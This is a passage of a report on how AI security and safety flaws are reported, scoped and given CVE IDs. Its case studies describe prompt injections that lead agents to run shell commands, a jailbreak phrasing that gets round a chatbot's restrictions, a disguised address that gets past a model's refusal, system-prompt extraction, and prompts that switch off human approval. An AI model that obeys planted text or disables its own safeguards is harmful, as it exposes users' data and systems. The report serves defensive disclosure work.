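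Just 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of particular types of AI flaw and recorded whether the policy accepted or excluded each one. The main results were:

| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
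| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of mentions, not of vendors or submitted reports. Three vendors explicitly accept jailbreaks, which is 27% of the 11 mentions but about 1% of the 264 vendors. With so few mentions, one changed policy would move the jailbreak figure by nine percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, probably because someone divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

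Vendors accept a flaw most readily if their policy describes it by the harm it does. Piao and colleagues support this approach, arguing that a vendor should pay to stop a leak of user data whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. A coordinator can therefore open the report with the harm. "An outsider can read customers' files" is more likely to reach the right team than "jailbreak of the support chatbot", even if both describe the same attack. This won't help if the attack only makes the model write something rude.

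Vendors also gave reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that finders could not reproduce it consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Reporters can answer some of these objections by including a success rate and showing who was harmed, but they can't do much about a vendor's inability to patch.

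### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, add AI to their ordinary policies. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct reporters to a separate channel that pays nothing.
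- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

A vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has such a policy, yet the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Most of the "restrictive" vendors have not refused reports either. They may be young companies without a security process, and they might still answer a coordinator who contacts them directly.

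Some vendors build their products on another company's model, so a vendor that receives a report may be unable to change the faulty component. Piao and colleagues recommend that these vendors forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which model they use. If a vendor does neither, the coordinator has to ask which model it uses.

Policies also change quickly. At least 20 vendors revised their terms on AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so between January and August 2025, when the study's data end. OpenAI's policy has changed substantially since then, so a coordinator needs to check the current policy for each case.

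### OpenAI's rules for hosted models

OpenAI published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and it also limits which ordinary vulnerabilities get an ID. OpenAI will generally assign one for a flaw in software it distributes, particularly if users have to act to fix it. It will generally not reserve one for a "server-side" issue, meaning a flaw in systems OpenAI runs itself. It also requires the flaw to be exploitable and important, and it gives no IDs for misconfigurations or for changes that only add another layer of defence.

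ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, so a flaw in a hosted model can fail on two separate grounds. The likely results for different reports are:

| Reported flaw | CVE ID from OpenAI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gets a hosted model to write malware | No | Model behaviour is out of scope |
| Prompt injection makes a hosted agent leak a user's files | Generally no | The flaw is server-side, even if OpenAI accepts it as a security issue |
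| A coding error on OpenAI's servers exposes conversations | Generally no | The flaw is server-side |
| A coding error in a desktop app lets an attacker run commands | Generally yes | OpenAI distributes the software and users must update it |

The policy does not mention prompt injection by name. If an injection worked through a desktop app, OpenAI would have to decide whether the fault was in the software or in the model's behaviour. The finder could argue for an ID on the grounds that users need to install an update.

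There is a reasonable case for not giving IDs to server-side flaws. Customers of a hosted service have nothing to install, and a scanner entry would only alert them to a problem the vendor has already dealt with. NVIDIA similarly proposes asking whether an ID for a model flaw would help users identify and fix the problem or merely restate a type of attack that works on every model.

But a customer may also want to know whether someone could have read its data before a flaw was fixed. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw confidential until there is a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and then works with them on a disclosure date. If the finder never publishes, a serious flaw in a hosted service could leave no public record. In January 2025 the CVE Board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", which are IDs for flaws that users can do nothing about.

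A finder doesn't need a CVE ID to get OpenAI to act, and may be paid. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of serious safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as text from an attacker that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme also covers OpenAI's agents performing forbidden actions on its website at scale. Safety and security staff triage the reports and can move them between this programme and OpenAI's security bug bounty, so a finder who picks the wrong one should not have to start again.

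OpenAI has also paid for jailbreaks, but under much narrower conditions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Finders had to apply, the programme ran only from April to June, and it covered the model only in the Codex desktop app, so a coordinator could not have used it for an ordinary jailbreak report.

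### Google and Anthropic

Google separates prompt attacks mainly by whether they affect someone other than the attacker. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. It accepted extraction of a model's hidden instructions only if they contained sensitive information. It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session.

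The email agent in the earlier example would probably have qualified, because hidden text made it send out someone else's invoice. The role-playing prompt that produced malware would not have qualified, because the only person who saw the malware had asked for it.

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google probably rewards the harmful result of a prompt injection and not the injection by itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope. This is too broad for prompt injection, because the accepted attacks listed in the same article include altering a victim's account and leaking sensitive data without the user's approval, and prompt injection is a common way to do both. Longpre and colleagues also found that Google accepts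 three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends only content violations elsewhere.

Google directs complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Outside finders often can't supply this information. But a feedback button is a poor channel for a coordinator, who needs a named contact, a reply and an agreed publication date. For a jailbreak that affects several companies, a coordinator would do better to ask Google's security team for a contact in the safety teams.

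Anthropic's position on CVE IDs is less settled. It became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* says its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because services are included, Anthropic could assign an ID to a flaw in hosted Claude, but the scope does not oblige it to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

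Anthropic also has two disclosure policies with similar names. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Reports about its own products generally fall under its Responsible Disclosure Policy, so a coordinator who reads only the first could follow the wrong procedure.

Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft and Meta give more detail than most vendors about how they judge AI reports. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws, and Meta lists factors that reduce a reward, such as limited access to internal systems. Meta also excludes problems that finders cannot consistently reproduce, which could rule out a jailbreak that works only one time in ten.

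### What has received CVE IDs

The CVE list contains far more ordinary bugs in AI software than attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. A set of language-model agents sorted them, with some agents proposing a category and others criticising the choice:

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
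| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain (traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks on the model or its learning) | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records concern conventional software bugs. Records of adversarial attacks have become more common since 2024, but Maugeri found few records for some types of attack in the standard list from NIST, the US standards agency.

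Maugeri's summary gives no error rates for the sorting, which matters because the categories are so small. If the agents wrongly labelled 0.5% of the other records as adversarial AI, they would create about 640 false entries, enough to account for nearly the whole category. The agents could also miss real cases, especially as many CVE descriptions are too short to show whether an attack involved a model.

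The total also depends heavily on what counts as AI. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, counts 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. That one year exceeds the roughly 2,000 that Maugeri found over his whole period. Trend Micro sells AI security products, so it has some reason to prefer a broad definition, though Maugeri's may be too narrow.

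Neither count measures how common model-behaviour flaws are. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, jailbreaks of its models will not appear on the list, however many people find them.

### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has spent two years on guidance about which AI flaws should receive IDs. Its AI Working Group began in August 2024 and in January 2025 was drafting a document for the CVE Board that would guide CNAs. The CVE Program (2025) reported that the group was also surveying CVE assignment and trying to clarify its terms.

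By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook covers prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files, the type of bug that affected SGLang. According to the minutes, members of the CVE Board were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. No final version appears to be public.

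*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of one of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that merely gets past a detector would generally not receive an ID, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. This distinction is close to Google's approach, which also depends on what the attacker achieves, and it fits the exception for imperfect filters in the current CNA rules.

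Until the playbook appears, those rules are the only binding guidance, and they leave most of the judgement about model behaviour to each CNA.

The CVE Program's newer *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign IDs to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products. It requires human validation, reproducible evidence and a check that no other CNA is responsible. It gives no guidance on flaws in the models themselves, such as whether a jailbreak should get an ID.

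### When a vendor says "out of scope"

When a vendor says a flaw is out of scope, the coordinator should first ask what the vendor means. The vendor may mean that its bug bounty won't pay for the flaw, or that its CVE policy doesn't allow it to assign the flaw an ID. In either case, the vendor may still want to know about the flaw.

The easiest next step is usually the vendor's safety channel, because the people who staff it may be able to change the model or its filters. Piao and colleagues do not know which departments receive these reports, and suggest that future researchers find out. A coordinator should therefore ask for a named contact, set a publication date and send the same evidence it would send to a security team.

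If the report needs a CVE ID, another CNA may be able to assign one. CERT/CC can do so when a vendor that is a CNA declines, and Spain's INCIBE has assigned an ID to a prompt injection. When a flaw falls outside every ordinary CNA's scope, one of the CVE Program's CNAs of last resort can assign the ID.

However, Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's July forum that these CNAs often have to decide with incomplete technical information and depend on suppliers to validate a flaw. An uncooperative supplier is a particular problem for a hosted model, since nobody outside the company can inspect the model. The CVE Program doesn't let the AI companies in the researcher pilot assign an ID instead if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Anthropic, for example, could not use the pilot to give an ID to a flaw in ChatGPT.

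An ID may also be rejected or disputed after it is assigned. The vulnerability database Vulners lists CVE-2026-35022, an ID for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that the responsible CNA later rejected. The CNA decided that the behaviour was intended because the tool's help text warned users to run its non-interactive mode only in directories they trusted. In other cases, the vendor and the CNA never agree, and the record stays marked as disputed. When the CVE Board discussed such records in October 2025, some participants wanted a group with several points of view to make the final decision. Others preferred to show both positions and let users decide.

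Seeking another CNA makes sense when a flaw has harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability in a product that users can identify. If a jailbreak produces only forbidden text, the coordinator could spend weeks arguing over an ID, and users would still have nothing to install.

A coordinator can instead publish a note without a CVE ID, as CERT/CC did for the Inception jailbreak. The note does not need the vendors' approval. Its main weakness is that many organisations look for new flaws through the CVE list or databases built on it, so a note that appears in neither will reach only those who follow the coordinator directly. A coordinator that chooses this option should put the model names and test date in the title or first lines to help people find the note through a web search.

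The last option is an incident database. Longpre and colleagues list several that take reports on any AI system, including the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID. These three publish reports but have no process for passing them on to other organisations, so an entry alone will not alert the vendor. They are mainly useful as a public record, particularly when a flaw has already hurt someone and no security programme will take it. Such cases are common. In the AI Incident Database, discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to their vendors, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The gap is large, although the database relies heavily on the news and so probably overstates the share of incidents that make good stories.

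Incident databases may also lack the technical detail a security team needs to reproduce an attack. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a format for AI security incidents that records the model, its intended use, the attack, the target and the resources the attacker needed. The format also records where the training data and model weights came from, since either can introduce a vulnerability. Reporters could copy much of this from the documentation developers publish with their models. A coordinator who uses FLARE-AI to reach both a database and a vendor still has to check that the vendor received the report.

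## Reports that involve both software and model behaviour

Some reports describe both a flaw in model behaviour and a conventional software bug. If the analyst treats such a report as only one of the two, the other may never reach anyone who can mitigate it.

Mixed reports take two forms. In a chain, the attacker uses one flaw to reach another. Typically, injected text gets a model to call a tool, and a bug in the tool then lets the attacker do something the tool's developer meant to prevent. In a bundle, a finder reports several flaws in a product at once, and each can be exploited without the others.

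CWE uses "chain" in much the same way. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a list of weaknesses that matter for AI products, defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another. It also defines a "composite", in which all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. The flaws in a bundle may have nothing in common except the product and the finder, so a bundle is neither a chain nor a composite.

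A coordinator needs to know whether a report describes a chain or a bundle, because a good fix to either link can stop a chain, while each flaw in a bundle needs its own fix.

### MS-Agent: a chain

MS-Agent is an open-source framework from ModelScope for building AI agents. Its Shell tool lets an agent run commands on the computer's operating system. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), numbered VU#431821, describes an attack that works like this:

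1. The attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a document or a piece of code.
2. A user asks the agent to summarise or analyse it.
3. The model follows the attacker's instructions and sends a command to the Shell tool.
4. The tool compares the command with a denylist, which is a set of patterns for commands it should refuse. The list is inadequate, so a harmful command can pass.
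5. The command runs on the host with MS-Agent's permissions.

The attacker could then change system files, steal data or move on to other machines. SecurityWeek reports that the tool had six layers of validation, but more layers don't help much if they all depend on recognising bad commands, because an attacker can look for one they miss. An SGLang reviewer raised the same objection to that project's pickle filter.

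CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published its note 46 days later, on 2 March, when the vendor had provided neither a patch nor a statement. It advised users to give the agent only trusted content, run it in a sandbox with minimal permissions, and replace the denylist with a strict allowlist of commands. Six days later, Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026) recommended upgrading to version 1.6.0 but did not describe what had changed. CERT/CC has not revised its note, which still lists no patch.

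### What "command injection" leaves out

CERT/CC filed the flaw as a command injection, CVE-2026-2256, which correctly directed the repair to the software. ModelScope can rewrite the filter without waiting for a better model. The record gives a version range, up to 1.6.0rc1, that a scanner can look for. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), Red Hat later listed five of its own products as affected, which it could hardly have done for a general tendency of language models to obey planted text.

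But the filing does little to address that tendency. CERT/CC explains that the attack starts with prompt injection, but does not say which model it worked on or how often it succeeded. Even with a perfect filter, the model might follow the attacker's instructions and misuse a command that the filter allows, or use a different tool. An agent that can read files and send messages could leak a private document without running any shell command.

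CERT/CC had fair reasons to concentrate on the filter. Prompt injection affects language models generally, and no developer has a complete fix for it. The people who install an agent framework often choose the model themselves, so it would have been hard to say which model developer to notify. Using a sandbox, as the note advises, also protects users if the model is hijacked in some other way. However, the note does not plainly warn that the model could still be hijacked after ModelScope fixes the filter.

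CISA's CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5 is less convincing. It assumes a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability, which is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description of an attacker who can run any command with the agent's permissions. Rating all three impacts as high would give 9.8. CISA may have assumed that most people run the agent with few permissions, but it gave no reason in the record.

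### How CNAs use CWE-1427

CERT/CC did not use CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection. It chose CWE-94, code injection, and CISA added CWE-77, command injection. Other CNAs have filed very similar chains as prompt injection. By mid-November 2026, 29 records used that type, according to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a CSIRT in Luxembourg. Some of them appear here beside MS-Agent:

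| Product | Attack | Weakness types | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | Planted text leads the agent to run shell commands | CWE-94, CWE-77 | 6.5 |
| Vibe-Trading | Planted text leads the agent to run shell commands as the system's most powerful user | CWE-1427 | 8.8 |
| LangAlpha | Planted text leads the agent to run commands in a sandbox and steal stored secrets | CWE-1427 | 8.8 |
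| Lavish | A website reads local files and sends prompts to the user's agent through an unprotected local server | CWE-73, CWE-306, CWE-346, CWE-1427 | 8.1 |

A search of the CVE list for CWE-1427 would therefore find Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha but miss MS-Agent. It would also return at least one doubtful entry. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for a flaw in an installer that allows "search order hijacking", in which a program loads an attacker's file instead of the intended one. The description refers to a language model only in the name of the weakness, so somebody may have picked the wrong number.

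MITRE's guidance partly explains the inconsistency. *CWE-1426*, its entry on failing to check a model's output, recommends CWE-77 for most prompt injections, CWE-78 if the result is an operating system command, and CWE-94 if the product feeds the model's output directly into something that executes code. A working group drafted the entry in mid-2024, a few months before CWE-1427 was available, which is probably why the entry omits it. MITRE compares many of these attacks to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a database command. In that comparison, the model only carries the attacker's text to the vulnerable component.

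MITRE also warns in its entry for CWE-1427 that indirect prompt injection, where the text comes from a third party, or jailbreaking may have a different root cause, but its examples include a chain in which prompt injection (CWE-1427) leads to code injection (CWE-94). Listing both weaknesses is the most informative way to file a chain, and CVE records allow it. GCVE shows one CVE record, for the code editor platform Eclipse Theia, that combines CWE-1427 with CWE-829, which covers using functionality from an untrusted source. For MS-Agent, CWE-1427 followed by CWE-78 would have described both steps.

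A chain can also start with a conventional software bug that gives the attacker access to the model. Lavish, an editor for web pages that AI agents produce, had a local server that did not check who was contacting it, so any website the user visited could send text to the agent.

### Millie: a bundle

On 31 March 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute published INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026). David Utón Amaya had found two flaws in Millie, a chatbot from the company 1millionbot, and INCIBE gave each its own CVE ID:

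- CVE-2026-4399 is a prompt injection. By phrasing a question in a particular true-or-false form, a user could get the chatbot to ignore its restrictions, give out prohibited information and do unrelated work at 1millionbot's expense.
- CVE-2026-4400 let somebody read another user's private conversation by changing the conversation ID in a request to the server. The attacker needed to have the ID but did not need to log in.

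INCIBE was right to give the two flaws separate records. The second is an ordinary failure to check permissions, and it would have been just as serious if human staff had written Millie's replies. A single record would have had to cover two unrelated problems with one description and one score.

1millionbot fixed both flaws in version 3.6.0. To stop the conversation leak, the server presumably now checks who is asking. The fix for the prompt injection is much less clear. INCIBE writes that the attack got around limits set during the model's training, and that an attacker could use 1millionbot's OpenAI API key, the credential through which OpenAI bills the company. Millie therefore probably ran on an OpenAI model, whose original training 1millionbot could not change. The company may have added a filter or rewritten its instructions to the model, and a differently worded question might still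 work. INCIBE does not describe the change or give the attack's success rate before or after it.

INCIBE also doesn't mention whether anyone told OpenAI. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy, so it probably wouldn't publish its own record, but it might still have wanted to see the prompt.

### Why the bypass outscored the privacy leak

Most people would worry more about strangers reading their conversations than about a chatbot doing someone's homework. INCIBE's scores put the two flaws in the opposite order. The settings behind them appear in NVD's *CVE-2026-4399 Detail* and NVD's *CVE-2026-4400 Detail*:

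| | Prompt injection | Conversation leak |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | High loss of confidentiality | None |
| Harm to other systems | None | High loss of confidentiality and integrity |

The leak scored lower partly because INCIBE rated it as difficult to exploit. INCIBE presumably chose that rating because the attacker must first obtain a conversation ID. The rating is reasonable if the IDs are long and random, but INCIBE does not describe them.

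The ratings for harm are harder to follow. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent" systems. INCIBE rated the leak as harming only other systems, not Millie, although the conversations came from 1millionbot's own server. It also recorded a high loss of integrity, but its description mentions only reading conversations, not changing them. If INCIBE had recorded the leak as a high loss of confidentiality in Millie, the ratings for the two flaws would have differed only in difficulty of exploitation.

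The prompt injection's rating of high confidentiality loss is also generous. INCIBE mentions "prohibited information" but no customer's data, and the clearest harm is that somebody else uses a service 1millionbot pays for. CVSS has no impact metric for that kind of misuse, so an analyst has to score it as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The NVD scored the prompt injection under the older CVSS 3.1 as a high loss of integrity with no loss of confidentiality. This gave a score of 7.5, which also appears in INCIBE's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-4399* (2026).

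The arithmetic follows NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first part measures how easy the attack is. CVSS gives a weight of 0.85 to an attack over a network, 0.77 to low complexity, 0.85 to an attack that needs no account, and 0.85 to one that needs no action by a victim:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The second part measures harm. A high loss has a weight of 0.56 and no loss has a weight of 0. With the three properties in the order confidentiality, integrity and availability, the NVD's choice gives:

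Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

The sum is 7.482, and CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 7.5.

If confidentiality suffers the high loss instead, as INCIBE believed, the 0.56 moves to the first bracket:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the score is again 7.5, and two analysts who disagree about what an attacker damaged can publish the same score.

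The disagreement affects how an organisation should respond. After a loss of confidentiality, it has to find out what information leaked and perhaps warn customers. After a loss of integrity, it should check whether anyone relied on the chatbot's false or unauthorised output. A CSIRT that copies only the 7.5 score into its queue can't tell which response to prepare.

The size of the loss changes the score. A slight loss has a weight of 0.22, which makes the impact about 1.412 and the total 5.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4400* (2026) gives the conversation leak 6.5 under CVSS 3.x. The leak would therefore have ranked first if the analyst had judged the harm from the chatbot's forbidden answers to be slight, which seems the better judgement based on the published description. A CSIRT that could deal with only one of the flaws should choose the leak.

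### The Librarian: a bundle with a chain inside it

The Librarian is an AI assistant that manages a user's email, calendar and documents. Aaron Portnoy of the security firm Mindgard audited it in October 2025. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026, VU#383552) lists six findings.

Four of the six flaws have CVE IDs and concern web_fetch, a tool that retrieves web pages. A user could use it to scan the company's internal network, read a list of running processes and reach a login page for the company's databases. The other two are ways to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. They have no CVE IDs, only the numbers VU#383552.1 and VU#383552.2.

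The web_fetch findings link a flaw in model behaviour to one in software. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025) explains that the model refused to visit a recognisable internal address but could be made to visit a disguised version. The model was in effect acting as the access check. The code that makes the request should do that job, rejecting internal destinations regardless of the model's output.

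According to Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*, the company's first replacement for the tool checked the address the user supplied but not the machine the address led to, and Mindgard got through again. CERT/CC reached a company representative only on 2 December, nearly eight weeks after Mindgard's first email. The representative said that the company had replaced the old mechanism in October and that an outside service now retrieved web pages.

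There was little dispute about web_fetch, but opinions differed on whether extracting the system prompt involved a vulnerability. The company told CERT/CC that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model". Mindgard considers system prompts sensitive because they help attackers plan, but agrees that the methods of extracting them are not themselves vulnerabilities. CERT/CC included these methods in its list of vulnerabilities anyway. The security company VulnCheck went further, assigning a CVE ID and a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.3 to a similar flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product.

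The company's answer is acceptable as long as nothing depends on keeping the prompt secret. Mindgard found that the prompt stated the user's subscription level. It did not show that the software relied on that text to decide which features a user could have, but if the software did, it would need a check in code instead. A coordinator who is told that a prompt is "not a secrecy boundary" should therefore ask whether it contains passwords or access rules. MITRE recommends designing products so that secrets don't have to be in the prompt.

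CERT/CC's note is unclear about which vulnerabilities remain unfixed. According to the overview, the company has fixed all of them. In CERT/CC's machine-readable copy, the four entries with CVE IDs each mention a fix, but the two system prompt entries do not. The status table on the web page marks all six as "unknown". The text also refers to CVE-2026-0614, VU#383552.3 and VU#383552.4, which are not in the list, perhaps because CERT/CC merged or dropped some entries while drafting.

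### A procedure for mixed reports

CERT/CC and INCIBE each did part of what a mixed report needs. Putting their good decisions together, and filling the gaps, gives four steps:

1. Split the report by fix.
2. Link the records.
3. Name an owner for each part.
4. Say in the advisory what remains after the patch.

To split a report, the analyst lists the changes that would reduce the harm and makes one part for each change, not for each symptom. In Lavish, a website could read files and send prompts to the agent because the server didn't check who was connecting to it. One update fixed both problems, and one CVE ID was enough. The two flaws in Millie needed different changes, even though 1millionbot released the changes together.

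When a report describes a chain of two flaws, the analyst can ask whether each could still do harm if the other were completely fixed. In the MS-Agent case, both could. With the filter fixed, a hijacked model could still misuse another tool, and with the model fixed, a user could still try to get a harmful command past the filter by asking for it directly. The case therefore has two parts, although the second may not need its own CVE ID. The questions for classifying a report apply to each part separately.

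Linking the records keeps the parts of a report connected. CERT/CC kept all six findings about The Librarian under one VU# number, and INCIBE put both Millie flaws in one advisory. Each CVE record should point to the shared advisory, and for a chain it should list the weakness types in the order the attacker uses them. Links also help downstream companies. Red Hat's customers may see only Red Hat's entry for MS-Agent, and they need a link from it to CERT/CC's advice about sandboxes.

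If the software patch is finished first, users should normally get it without waiting for the developer to retrain the model. The coordinator can leave the prompt that triggers the model flaw out of the first advisory and later add what it learns about the model. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows for the cost of retraining when a vendor asks for more time, as long as the vendor protects users in the meantime, for example with filters.

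An owner is a named person who can make the change and has agreed to be responsible for it by a set date. A company's general security address is not enough if the part belongs to its safety team. The model's developer does not have to own every behavioural part. 1millionbot couldn't retrain an OpenAI model, but it could decide what Millie had access to and test whether the reported trick still worked. If the company declines to change anything, as TheLibrarian.io did with its system prompt, the coordinator should record that the company accepts the risk, which is more useful to customers than "unknown".

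The last step takes only a few sentences in the advisory. If ModelScope confirms that version 1.6.0 repairs the filter, CERT/CC could write that the update blocks the reported commands, that the agent may still follow instructions hidden in what it reads, and that operators should keep it in a sandbox after upgrading. For the three cases, the result might look like this:

| Case | Part | Owner | What may remain |
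|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | Command filter | ModelScope | Harmful uses of permitted commands |
| MS-Agent | Model obeys planted text | The operator, for limits on the agent; the model's developer, for training | Misuse of the agent's other tools |
| Millie | Access to conversations | 1millionbot | Nothing known, if the server now checks permissions |
| Millie | Evasion of restrictions | 1millionbot, with a copy of the report to OpenAI | Reworded versions of the prompt |
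| The Librarian | Requests to internal addresses | TheLibrarian.io | Nothing known, though somebody should test the new service |
| The Librarian | Disclosure of the system prompt | TheLibrarian.io, which accepts the risk | Users can probably still extract the prompt |

### Closing the case too early

Closing the whole case when a software patch arrives is risky, even though the patch gives the coordinator a version number and a date. Amazon patched Strands Agents Tools, its set of tools for AI agents, three times for flaws that a prompt could exploit. GCVE lists a flaw from 3 August 2026 that let a malicious prompt turn off human approval for shell commands, which Amazon fixed in version 0.8.0. On 25 August Amazon disclosed that a prompt could bypass the approval step for running Python code, a flaw it fixed in 0.8.5. In October it fixed a third flaw, which let a prompt switch off the masking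 of passwords and other secrets.

Each patch fixed a real bug, and each flaw warranted its own ID because Amazon had to change different code. But in all three cases, a model under an attacker's influence could switch off a safeguard that it should not have been able to control. A coordinator who receives the first such report should ask the vendor to check its other tools for the same mistake before closing the case. Such a check might have spared users two rounds of emergency updates here, though it would not have made the model harder to hijack.

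The behavioural part needs different criteria for closure. Mindgard may refuse to consider a case closed if simply rewording the prompt gets around the fix. MITRE advises retesting whenever the vendor changes the model or its weights. A coordinator can't keep a case open forever, so it could close this part once the vendor has supplied results for reworded prompts and the advisory describes the remaining risk. The vendor should repeat the tests itself if it later changes the model.

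### Counting one flaw twice

Splitting a report can go too far. The Librarian's four CVE IDs all concern web_fetch, and at least three describe what a user could reach because the tool accepted internal addresses. A single check on the destination would have blocked the port scan, the process list and the database login page. By the test of separate fixes, those three look like one vulnerability with three consequences. The internal pages also needed better protection of their own, but CERT/CC describes all three CVEs as flaws in web_fetch.

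Extra CVE IDs make a product look worse than it is and give IT departments more entries to check against the same update. They can also exaggerate what a finder proved. CERT/CC writes that an attacker could use the database page to log in to the company's backend, but Mindgard stopped its audit at the login page and did not try to log in. A separate CVE entry for that page makes it look like a proven route into the databases.

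Double counting is also likely when a finder reports a chain to two companies. The agent's maker might assign a CVE ID to the command execution flaw while the model's developer opens a case for prompt injection, and neither knows about the other. The coordinator should ask the finder at the start who else has the report. If two IDs exist for the same fix, the CNAs can reject one and refer readers to the other.

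The reverse mistake is to give one ID to two flaws that need separate fixes. If the vendor repairs only one, a scanner will mark the product as safe once it detects the new version number. This is more dangerous than assigning an extra ID, which mostly wastes time, because it can leave a flaw open that everybody believes is fixed.

### When each vendor blames the other

When an attack combines a software bug with a flaw in model behaviour, the product's maker and the model's developer can usually each plausibly blame the other. In the invented email agent example, the maker can blame the model for following a malicious instruction, and the model's developer can answer that nobody should connect a language model to a shell without a proper barrier. Both companies may close their tickets while the attack still works.

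The coordinator can put both companies in the same VINCE case without deciding who is right, and ask each what it could change without the other's help, and by when. For example, ModelScope could tighten its filter regardless of which model its users chose, and a model developer could add the planted text to its tests without waiting for ModelScope to reply. If the companies still disagree by the publication date, the advisory can include both of their statements.

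If only one company will act, it should usually be the one that gave the model its tools. Within days, it can remove a dangerous tool or require a person to approve its use, and either change also protects against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. The model's developer should still receive the report, because the same prompt may work on agents from companies that don't know about it.

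## Whether coordinators should separate the two kinds of flaw

Mixed reports are awkward for anyone who wants to handle software bugs and model-behaviour flaws separately. Somebody would have to split a case like MS-Agent on arrival, or send all of it to a team that understands half. But staff who apply the same rules to everything may treat a jailbreak as a software bug with a missing version number. Coordinators have three main options:

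- a single process, with the same rules for every report
- shared intake, with specialists who join once staff have classified a report
- a separate process for model-behaviour flaws, with its own rules and public records

### A single process

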